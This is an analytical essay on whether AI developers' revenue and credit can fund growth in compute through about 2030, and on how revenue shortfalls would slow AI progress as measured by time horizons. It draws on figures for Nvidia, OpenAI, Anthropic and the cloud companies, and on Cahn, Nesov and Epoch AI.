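| Cloud companies that build and rent out capacity | The developer can pay its rent, or another tenant will | The cloud company finds a new tenant or writes off part of its investment. |

Shareholders rely on the most optimistic forecasts. Damodaran calculated that Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion in yearly revenue to justify a price of $2 trillion. Lenders need much less revenue, but they gain nothing if the borrower does better than expected. Someone who buys shares with a 30% chance of a tenfold gain triples their money on average, even if the shares otherwise become worthless. A lender who charges 9% interest would lose heavily at the same odds.

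CoreWeave, which borrows to buy chips and rents them out, shows how quickly lenders can change their minds. By mid-October 2026, bonds that it had issued in April were trading below 80% of their face value, according to 龙, in *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱*. A buyer at that price would earn more than 15% a year if CoreWeave repaid in full. Insurance against a default cost 8.81% of the insured amount each year. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption, that price implies a default rate of 14.7% a year. The chance of a default within five years is then:

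1 − e^(−5 × 0.147) ≈ 52%

Sellers of this insurance charge extra for bearing the risk, so the true chance is probably lower. CoreWeave had $104.2 billion of unfilled orders, but it had to pay for chips before its customers paid it.

Borrowing costs have also risen for safer borrowers. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on top-rated data center bonds rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% in November. The US government is borrowing almost $2 trillion a year from many of the same lenders, so part of the increase has little to do with doubts about AI.

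Higher rates alone would not stop most projects. A company that borrows $50 billion and repays it over five years owes about $11.5 billion a year at 5% interest, $12.2 billion at 7% and $14.9 billion at 15%. Chips lose their value so quickly that the loan has to be repaid over a short period, so most of each payment is principal. A year's delay in revenue does far more damage than two extra points of interest. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all. A large European bank was already near its limit for lending to technology companies in October, according to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026).

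Nvidia has tried to widen the pool of lenders. In August 2026, it and six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, set up platforms to raise over $500 billion for companies that build AI infrastructure. Critics worry about circular financing, in which a chipmaker funds the orders it receives. Gul (2026) replies in *AI's future runs through credit desks* that most of the platforms' money will come from outsiders such as pension funds and insurers. If so, Nvidia's sales would be better evidence of real demand, but a shortfall in AI revenue would also hurt people who never chose to invest in AI.

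### Cahn's calculation

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked in 2023 how much revenue would justify the industry's spending on chips. Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question* contains his update of June 2024:

required revenue = Nvidia's yearly sales × 2 × 2

The first doubling covers the energy, buildings and generators in the rest of the data center, since Cahn assumed chips were half of the total cost. The second gives the business that buys the computing power a gross margin of 50%. In 2023, sales of $50 billion led to a requirement of $200 billion. By June 2024, the sales forecast was about $150 billion, which raised the requirement to $600 billion.

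Cahn then subtracted roughly $100 billion for new AI revenue, most of it a deliberately generous allowance of $5–10 billion for each of ten technology companies. He called the remaining $500 billion a hole. OpenAI, which had most of the AI revenue he could identify, had revenue of $3.4 billion a year.

He also expected Nvidia's next chip, the B100, to bring a final surge in demand. Nvidia's sales have instead nearly tripled from the level he used. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had data center revenue of $107.6 billion. Cahn's method now gives:

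$107.6 billion × 4 quarters × 2 × 2 ≈ $1.72 trillion

Using forecast sales, as Cahn did, would make the result slightly higher. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that this quarter has an extra week. Adjusting for that week and for the 7% of revenue that comes from other products gives a requirement of about $1.8 trillion.

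The gap is far larger in dollars than it was in 2024, but smaller relative to revenue. Cahn's $600 billion was 176 times OpenAI's revenue at the time. The new figure of $1.72 trillion is 13 times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even 13 times overstates the problem, because the formula compares revenue from one year with chips that will earn money for several. Cahn's figure is the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their whole life. If sales stayed level, that would also be the revenue needed each year. But Nvidia's data center sales have been roughly doubling every year. If chips earn evenly over five years, the share of the requirement that falls in the current year is:

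(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.39

The industry would then need about $670 billion this year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Required revenue |
|---|---|
| Cahn's original assumptions | $1.7 trillion |
| Chips are 65% of the total cost instead of 50% | $1.3 trillion |
| The buyer's margin is 25% | $1.1 trillion |
| The buyer's margin is 70% | $2.9 trillion |
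| The cloud company also keeps a 30% margin | $2.5 trillion |
| Other chipmakers' sales add a quarter to Nvidia's | $2.2 trillion |
| Chips earn evenly over five years while sales double each year | $0.7 trillion |

The revenue requirement depends most on timing and margins. Anthropic's accounts give some support to Cahn's margin, since compute and infrastructure took 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, leaving 45%. The timing correction works only while chip sales keep doubling. If sales level off, the requirement rises over the next four years to the full $1.7 trillion, as older and smaller purchases drop out of the average. A slowdown in building would therefore relieve lenders at first, but the industry would have to earn more and more from the chips it already has.

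In mid-2026, Cahn published a new figure of $3 trillion, according to a TechCrunch report reprinted in StrictlyVC's *openai loses top exec fidji simo*. He started from $1.5 trillion of infrastructure spending for the year and doubled it. Twice Nvidia's sales is only about $860 billion, so most of the difference between $3 trillion and $1.7 trillion comes from his higher estimate of spending.

### Required revenue and forecast revenue

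Analysts calculate required revenue from costs, so the figure doesn't show how much customers will pay. If Nvidia doubled its prices and sold the same number of chips, Cahn's figure would double even if AI customers hadn't changed their plans. Judging whether the industry is likely to fall short requires a separate forecast of what customers will spend.

Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion in total revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner forecasts they will get at most $3.6 trillion from businesses and consumers. The spending is nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, according to Dhruvaraj (2026) in *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by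 2030*.

The $4.9 trillion shortfall is probably an overestimate. A data center that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030, so a calculation that stops in 2030 counts much of the cost but little of the income. Gartner's forecast may also be too low, because its figure for 2025 spending on generative AI models was less than the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic alone booked that year. Still, revenue through 2030 would have to be more than double Gartner's forecast to meet the requirement.

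A Columbia Business School model estimates that US AI capacity built by 2032 would need $3.55 trillion a year in revenue once the industry matures, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). The model assumes nearly $9 trillion of investment in 188 gigawatts, or $48 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Huang's figure. The consultancy Bain estimates a need for $6 trillion a year by 2031, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*. OpenAI projects revenue of $350 billion for 2030, about a tenth of the Columbia requirement and 6% of Bain's.

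### Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026

Anthropic raised its money before it needed it. By the time it filed for its share sale in October, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, for about $81 billion, in the largest initial public offering on record. If all of that went to the company, it has roughly $212 billion before fees. The shares were trading 45% above the offer price on December 4.

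That cash would last Anthropic about four years even if revenue stopped growing, provided it bought only the compute it has already contracted for. This assumes that revenue stays at October's run rate of $81 billion and that costs other than compute take 35% of it, as they did in the first half of 2026 (excluding stock pay). Anthropic would be about $18 billion short in the first year and $64 billion short in each later year. If revenue halved, the cash would last almost three years. Anthropic will probably sign new contracts, which would shorten both periods.

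OpenAI has a similar amount of money but is using it much faster. Forlini cites a source who said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and a report that it expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than planned. If the $130 billion is all cash, it would last until late 2029 at that rate, until the summer of 2028 if the burn grew by half each year, or until early 2028 if the burn doubled each year.

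Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (AiSeek, 2026, *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion*). In the autumn it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Ma puts commitments at about $11 billion at the end of October. OpenAI was still struggling to complete the round in December (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*).

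The $20 billion round is too small to decide whether OpenAI survives, since it covers only about five months of the company's cash burn. OpenAI could also probably fill the round by accepting a lower price. The sale would give buyers 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and 2.3% at March's $852 billion. But a fall in the valuation would make it harder to pay employees in shares and set a poor starting price for the public offering OpenAI plans for 2027.

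That offering matters much more, because OpenAI's plan through 2030 puts compute and infrastructure costs about $96 billion above projected revenue, before salaries. If revenue over those years came in 20% below plan, the gap would grow by about $150 billion, which is more money than OpenAI now has. The same shortfall would also make shares harder to sell. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, investors would be paying about 25 times OpenAI's run rate. At that multiple, the $12 billion by which OpenAI missed its November target corresponds to $300 billion of valuation. Slow growth therefore reduces revenue and makes fundraising harder for a developer that relies on new investors, while a developer that already has the money loses only the revenue.

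Lack of capital can't fully explain OpenAI's difficulty, because investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares a few weeks later. The two companies draw on similar investors, so Anthropic's offering may have taken some of the money that OpenAI could have raised. According to Ma, analysts at Bank of America thought capital was still plentiful for borrowers with good credit ratings. The contrast between the two developers is consistent with investors having become more selective.

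### How much the cloud companies can carry

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These companies long paid for their data centers out of profits from advertising, shopping and software, but those profits are no longer enough. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was –$5.9 billion in the second quarter, its first negative quarter. Amazon's was –$7.6 billion over twelve months.

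Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027 and to bring in $1.1 trillion of cash from operations, according to 龙. It also expects them to borrow at least 35% of their capital spending, or over $400 billion. The gap between spending and cash flow is $100 billion, so the rest of the borrowing probably pays for dividends, share buybacks and old debts. The companies could cut buybacks before they had to cut construction.

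Meta's position is more strained. The credit rating agency S&P Global changed its outlook on the company to negative in October, citing negative cash flow and uncertain spending plans. Meta then announced that it would raise $95 billion by selling shares, although it said it had enough money for its current needs. Ma reports that its directors wanted to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". If other companies also raise money early because they fear a shortage of capital, they could cause one.

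### Whether markets will end the scaling of compute

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, argued that investors would force developers to slow down before AI paid for itself. Its first evidence was company valuations. Nvidia was worth $2.5 trillion, although AI that could design chips would leave little need for its engineers. OpenAI was worth about four times as much as Anthropic, although it had no obvious lead in the race to superhuman AI. Both valuations made sense if investors expected AI to matter about as much as search engines and valued OpenAI for its consumer brand.

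Such investors would tolerate losses only until the sums became too large or the stock market fell. Developers would then have to move money and staff from research to products, and progress would slow. The essay forecast this shift within 12 to 18 months, or by about the end of 2026.

Later events contradicted much of this. The essay doubted a scenario in which OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion within a year on $26 billion of revenue, while data center investment reached $500 billion a year. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, when its run rate was about $25 billion, and Ma puts the largest cloud companies' spending for the year at $800 billion. The essay also assumed that AI developers had to choose between advancing research and making money, and expected the money to come from uses such as customer service. Instead, coding agents sold best, and AI developers use them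 in their own research. Anthropic moved close to breaking even while spending heavily on research.

The essay was more accurate about investors' patience. In October 2026, AI shares fell and OpenAI cut its fundraising target. So far this has had little effect on total spending, since Nvidia still expects its sales to rise.

A commenter on the essay suggested that a developer could become profitable by cutting research. This is harder than it looks from Anthropic's accounts, where serving customers takes only a small part of revenue. Much of the research budget is compute, which a developer with firm contracts must keep paying for. OpenAI would have to halve its costs, excluding stock pay, to break even, and the commenter doubted that it could make the cuts quickly. Even if the cuts saved the company, they would end the growth in its research compute, which is the outcome the essay predicted.

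Another commenter replied that frontier AI could survive inside profitable technology companies if investors abandoned the startups. Google was already building leading models, and OpenAI and Anthropic could turn to Microsoft and Amazon. The companies' cash flows support this argument if spending stays near its present level, but not if it keeps growing rapidly. If spending rose from $1.2 trillion in 2027 to $1.8 trillion in 2028 while cash from operations rose by 20%, the gap between them would grow from $100 billion to almost $500 billion.

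The largest cloud companies also account for a shrinking share of the spending. They bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the latest quarter, about 70% more than a year earlier. Sales to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. Many of these buyers lack large profits from other businesses, so a credit squeeze could substantially reduce chip orders even if Google and Microsoft kept building.

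Cloud companies forecast that their free cash flow will rise sharply in 2028, according to a note by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, cited in the report that StrictlyVC reprinted. If the revenue behind those forecasts arrives a year late, the companies will have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars more to keep building at the planned rate.

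## How much training compute different revenue paths would buy

Outside money can bring a purchase of compute forward by a few years, but in the long run a developer can use only as much as its revenue pays for. A revenue forecast is therefore also a forecast of compute. Converting one into the other takes four more numbers:

R&D compute = revenue × share spent on compute ÷ yearly cost of a gigawatt × share used for R&D × computation per gigawatt

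A gigawatt here measures how much electricity the data centers can draw. It is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant.

### From dollars to operations

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or 48% of its revenue, by Forlini's figures. OpenAI's share is much higher. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its revenue for the year will probably be about $35 billion. It is therefore fair to assume that a developer spends half its revenue on compute if that revenue covers its costs, but not if it relies on investors.

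Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, broke down the yearly cost of a gigawatt of compute in *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025).

| Part of the cost | To build | Useful life | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and power supply | $10–15 billion | 10–15 years | $1–2 billion |
| Servers and networking | $30–35 billion | about 5 years | $6–7 billion |
| Electricity and maintenance | – | – | $2.0–2.5 billion |
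| Cloud company's profit | – | – | about $2 billion |
| Total | $40–50 billion | – | $11–13 billion |

Market prices are similar. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put them at $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. OpenAI seems to pay close to the top of that range. It had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and outside forecasters expect it to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If capacity grew at a steady rate, it would average about 3.4 gigawatts over the year, so spending $50 billion would mean paying nearly $15 billion per gigawatt.

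How much compute a given revenue buys depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI estimates that a large cloud company pays $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt of data center capacity. That cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

The share of compute spending left for R&D depends on how much revenue each gigawatt of inference compute brings in. Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 billion per gigawatt. If a gigawatt costs $12.5 billion, serving customers takes a quarter of revenue. A company that spends half its revenue on compute then has another quarter of revenue left for R&D compute, which matches the even split in Amodei's example. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that R&D's share of compute spending was larger, closer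 to three quarters.

Nesov also estimated how much computation a gigawatt provides, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000–500,000 Nvidia chips in 2026, which can together perform about 1.1 × 10^21 arithmetic operations per second. He assumed that a training run lasts three and a half months, or 9.2 million seconds, and achieves 40% of that speed:

1.1 × 10^21 × 40% × 9.2 million ≈ 4 × 10^27 operations

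This is what a whole gigawatt could do, and a training run that uses only part of it would be smaller. Speed also depends on the chip design. Nesov calculated that a gigawatt of Google's Ironwood chips would be about twice as fast as the Abilene site. The computation that chips provide per dollar has grown 1.3–1.4× a year, so at the faster rate the same money buys about 2.7 times as much after three years.

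### Three revenue paths

As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table below starts with a developer whose revenue run rate is $50 billion at the end of 2026, as OpenAI's probably will be, and extends that revenue for three years at three growth rates. The lowest rate is the median for the seven US companies whose revenue grew from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The table assumes that half of revenue is spent on compute, at $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year. The last column also assumes that the largest training run lasts three and a half months and uses a fifth of the developer's compute, the share that Dean expected training runs to take in 2027.

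| Growth per year | Revenue, end of 2029 | Spent on compute | Capacity | Largest run (10^27 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | $1,350 billion | $675 billion | 54 GW | about 120 |
| 2× | $400 billion | $200 billion | 16 GW | about 34 |
| 1.3× | $110 billion | $55 billion | 4.4 GW | about 9 |

The highest path buys about 12 times as much capacity as the lowest. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace a twelvefold increase takes:

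ln 12.3 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.3 years

This understates the delay for a developer that stays on the lowest path. If its revenue kept growing at 1.3× a year, it would need almost ten more years to afford 54 gigawatts at the same price. By comparison, raising the price from $10 billion to $15 billion cuts each capacity by only a factor of 1.5.

The lowest path would pay for less capacity in 2029 than OpenAI is likely to have at the end of 2026. Investors' money has let the company buy compute several years before half its revenue could pay for it. If revenue grew only 1.3× a year, OpenAI would have to keep raising money, spend a much larger share of revenue on compute, or shrink.

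The table also assumes that the developer knew its future revenue when it ordered. If it had to order a year ahead and bought only what its current revenue could support, it would have 18, 8 or 3.4 gigawatts at the end of 2029, depending on the revenue path. This would reduce the fastest-growing developer's compute by two thirds and the slowest-growing developer's by less than a quarter.

Supply is a problem mainly for the highest path. Only five data centers of a gigawatt or more were due to start operating in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. He thinks it would be difficult for OpenAI and Anthropic to have 50 gigawatts each by the end of 2028, because they would have to take 70–80% of new capacity. To outbid everyone else, they might have to pay $25–50 billion per gigawatt per year.

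The highest path reaches 54 gigawatts a year later than that, so one developer might be able to buy that much at a lower price, but two would probably push prices up sharply. $675 billion buys 27 gigawatts at $25 billion per gigawatt and 13.5 at $50 billion, which is less than the middle path buys at today's price.

### Nesov's slowdown argument

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov asked how long training compute could keep growing at its recent pace. He compared the roughly 24,000 chips OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the planned Abilene site. The Abilene site's total computing speed was about 160 times higher, an increase of 3.55× a year over four years. Better chips accounted for about 1.4× a year and higher spending for most of the rest.

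He estimated that the Abilene system would cost $22–28 billion and that spending on the largest system was growing 2.35× a year. At that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he considered just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI became far more capable. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only 1.4× a year, from better chips, and a tenfold increase would take nearly seven years instead of less than two. Nesov calculated that training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

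When he wrote this in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was about $8 billion. The next table recalculates the revenue his trend requires. It keeps his growth in spending but sets the yearly cost of the 2026 system at $12.5 billion, because his later breakdown puts the cost of building a gigawatt at $40–50 billion. It assumes that half of revenue buys compute and that half of that compute is in a single training system.

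| Year | Building cost in Nesov's argument | Recalculated yearly cost | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $12.5 billion | $50 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion | $70 billion | $280 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion | $385 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion in October 2026 is more than enough for the first row. Its forecast of $190–200 billion for 2028 is about 30% short of the revenue in the second row, and OpenAI's projection of $350 billion for 2030 is less than a quarter of the revenue in the third. On the companies' forecasts, revenue alone would stop supporting the trend by about 2028, even though their combined run rate has grown more than tenfold since Nesov wrote. Anthropic would have to grow about 1.8× a year from October to reach the revenue the trend requires in 2028, and 2× a year to reach what it requires in 2030. It grew at an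 annualized rate of 2.4× over the three months to October, which would be enough for both if it lasted.

Nesov's 1.4× assumes that spending stops growing altogether. If developers keep spending the same shares of revenue on compute and R&D, R&D compute grows as fast as revenue multiplied by the improvement in chips:

| Revenue growth per year | R&D compute growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
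|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2× | 1.6 |
| 2× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.8 |
| None | 1.4× | 6.8 |

If revenue grew 1.3× a year, a 2,000-fold increase in training compute would take about 13 years instead of 22, which would still be a large slowdown.

One commenter on Nesov's essay made a less pessimistic estimate from the supply side. He expected the output of AI chips to grow 1.3× a year in the long run and their performance 1.2×, or about 1.56× combined. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.8 times slower than the recent pace, while Nesov's estimate is 3.7 times slower. He also thought chipmakers would have to accept lower profit margins once spending slowed, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that margins could fall this way only once, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

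Nesov also doubted that developers could make good use of so much compute by training on text. He estimated that an efficient model trained on the 2028 system might need 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers could perhaps reach that total by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but he thought this would probably work poorly. He expected them to use much of the compute for other things, such as training on video.

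### Lead times and buying in stages

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would also slow because larger projects take longer to complete. It estimated the lead time at each level of a developer's investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million–$1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
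| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that stock was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a little under two tenfold increases, so applying the rule directly gives a delay of less than two years. Epoch AI gets about five years because it lets the delays accumulate as the stock grows. It also thinks the effect of scale on lead times could plausibly be half as large.

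Uncertain revenue adds to the delay because it gives buyers a reason to order in stages. In the illustration, a developer that ordered all 16 gigawatts of the middle path at once would owe $200 billion a year. If its revenue followed the lowest path, half of that revenue would cover only $55 billion, leaving $145 billion uncovered every year until the contract ended. If it instead ordered 4 gigawatts and waited a year, its revenue would by then be about $150 billion, $100 billion or $65 billion, and it would have a much better idea of which path it was on. But waiting would delay the other 12 gigawatts by a year if demand turned out to be strong.

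A developer can sign a large contract without committing to the full amount from the start. Nesov gives the example of a five-year, $300 billion contract for about 5 gigawatts. If the cloud company builds only 2 gigawatts at first, the developer has to pay about $25 billion a year, and the rest of the contract can depend on the developer's growth.

Longer lead times slow staged buying, because an investor who wants to see what one expansion earns before buying the next has to wait for it to open. But developers may not need to wait that long, because they see each month what customers pay for the capacity already running. Anthropic kept signing large contracts in the second half of 2026 without waiting for earlier orders to arrive.

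The slowdown Epoch AI predicted has not appeared so far. OpenAI plans to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025, compared with the 2.2× growth in the forecast. Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is only weak evidence against the argument for a slowdown, because the longest delays come from new chip factories and would affect a developer only at a much larger scale.

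### How training can outgrow the budget

A developer can grow its largest training run faster than its total compute for a while by taking compute from other uses. In 2025, Epoch AI thought this could keep training runs growing 5× a year for another one or two years.

A developer's largest training run can't grow faster than its total compute indefinitely. If total compute grows 2.2× a year and the largest run grows 5×, the run's share of the total grows about 2.3× a year. A run that starts at 10% of the total would take 23% after one year and 52% after two, and would need more compute than the developer has before the end of the third. Long before then, the developer would be turning away customers, which would reduce the revenue that pays for next year's compute, or cancelling experiments, which would make it harder to find better training methods.

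Developers can also gain a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4× a year and the world's about 3×. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's rate held, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

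Dylan Patel expects their share to rise sooner. He estimated that the two companies would take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. Because most of the world's compute is only a year or two old, companies that take a large share of new capacity soon hold a large share of the total.

The two companies need enough revenue to outbid other users for this share. They currently earn much more per gigawatt than most buyers can, but Dylan Patel thought they could lose some of that advantage if regulation or safety concerns kept them from releasing their best models. A developer with disappointing revenue would find it harder to buy a larger share when it most needed one to keep its training runs growing.

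Once the two companies have taken most of the available share of the world's compute, their own can grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4× growth would then require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Amodei made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February. He thought AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, far too slow to support compute that triples every year.

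### Shortages of chips and power

A developer with enough money may still be unable to buy more compute, because chip factories take years to expand. Dean expected the output of AI chips to grow about 1.65× a year through 2027 and then only about 1.25× a year, as AI used up the spare capacity in advanced factories. With chips improving 1.35× a year, growth in the total computing power of each year's new chips would fall from 2.2× to 1.7× a year.

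Dwarkesh Patel doubted that such limits could hold for long. He estimated that investing about $6 billion in chip factories adds enough capacity to make an extra gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt can bring in $100 billion of revenue a year. With returns that large, someone should be willing to pay for more factories. Dylan Patel agreed that supply would expand but thought it would take years, because companies far up the supply chain are slow to believe that demand will last. Chip factories depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Zeiss was planning for about 100 of the most advanced machines a year by 2030, and Dylan Patel thought it should plan for more.

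The suppliers' caution is reasonable for the same reason the developers' caution is. A mirror maker that expands has to forecast AI revenue even further ahead than a developer does, with less information about the developers' customers.

Electricity mostly affects when capacity becomes available. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that getting power quickly matters more to a data center's returns than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value.

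Shortages make compute less sensitive to revenue than the three paths suggest. If revenue grows quickly across AI developers, they bid up the price of scarce capacity, and if it grows slowly, the price probably falls. If a gigawatt cost $25 billion on the highest path and $10 billion on the lowest, the developer would have 27 gigawatts on the highest path and 5.5 on the lowest. The gap would shrink from twelvefold to fivefold, and a fivefold gap is about a year and a half of growth at 3× a year.

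## What revenue shortfalls would do to AI timelines

A developer that earns less than expected can buy less compute, so its later models will probably be worse than planned. To estimate how long a revenue shortfall would delay AI progress, a forecaster needs to know how progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a rule that the rate of progress is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute, so if that growth rate halves, each step takes twice as long.

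One measure of AI progress is time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates time horizon mostly from software tasks. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

### Why time horizon would follow compute

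A model's time horizon depends on how much compute went into training it and how good the training algorithms were. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the compute, it counts as doubling the compute. Training compute multiplied by this algorithmic factor is called effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, and they estimate the power at about 0.45. Ten times as much effective compute then makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. With growth rates in logarithms, the relationship becomes a sum:

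growth in time horizon = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)

Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. More experiments speed up the search, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find:

growth in algorithms = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here E is experimental compute, A is the algorithmic factor, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, A's growth speeds up or slows down until the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. From then on, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about 0.95 for OpenAI, and calculate that the adjustment takes only months when compute is growing quickly.

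If training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. The two steps then combine:

growth in time horizon = 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) × growth in R&D compute ≈ 0.89 × growth in R&D compute

If R&D compute growth fell from 4× to 2× a year, compute would take twice as long to double. Time horizon growth would halve, lengthening its doubling time from seven months to 14. Including researcher numbers in the model changes this only slightly. If staff numbers kept growing at their usual rate, the same compute slowdown would reduce time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

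Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption of a fixed power on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size. The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.906. The largest models fell a little below the line, probably partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

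The test supports only the first step of the argument, because models within a family don't differ in their algorithms. It also showed some sign of diminishing returns to compute, which would make a slowdown worse. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, a slowdown delayed when AI could do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's plans for compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. Under those plans, OpenAI's compute would roughly follow its past trend until 2028 and then grow more slowly. With that slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks would be delayed by seven years.

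The delay is longer for the 80% standard because models reach it later, after more years of slow growth. If the growth rate halves at the end of 2028, a milestone due at the end of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the end of 2033 arrives five years late.

A single bad year delays a developer much less than a lasting fall in growth does. If a developer has to cut its R&D compute in half but then resumes growth of 4× a year, it stays about six months behind its old path. The next table applies the rule to steady revenue growth, assuming that developers spend a constant share of revenue on R&D and that chips improve 1.4× a year.

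| Revenue growth per year | R&D compute growth per year | Doubling time of time horizon | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2× | 6.5 months | 1.8 |
| 2× | 2.8× | 9 months | 2.5 |
| 1.3× | 1.8× | 16 months | 4.3 |
| None | 1.4× | 28 months | 7.7 |

### A trend that has sped up

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take about 2.6 more doublings. At the current pace, models would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by about September 2027, well before even the 2029 date that assumed no slowdown.

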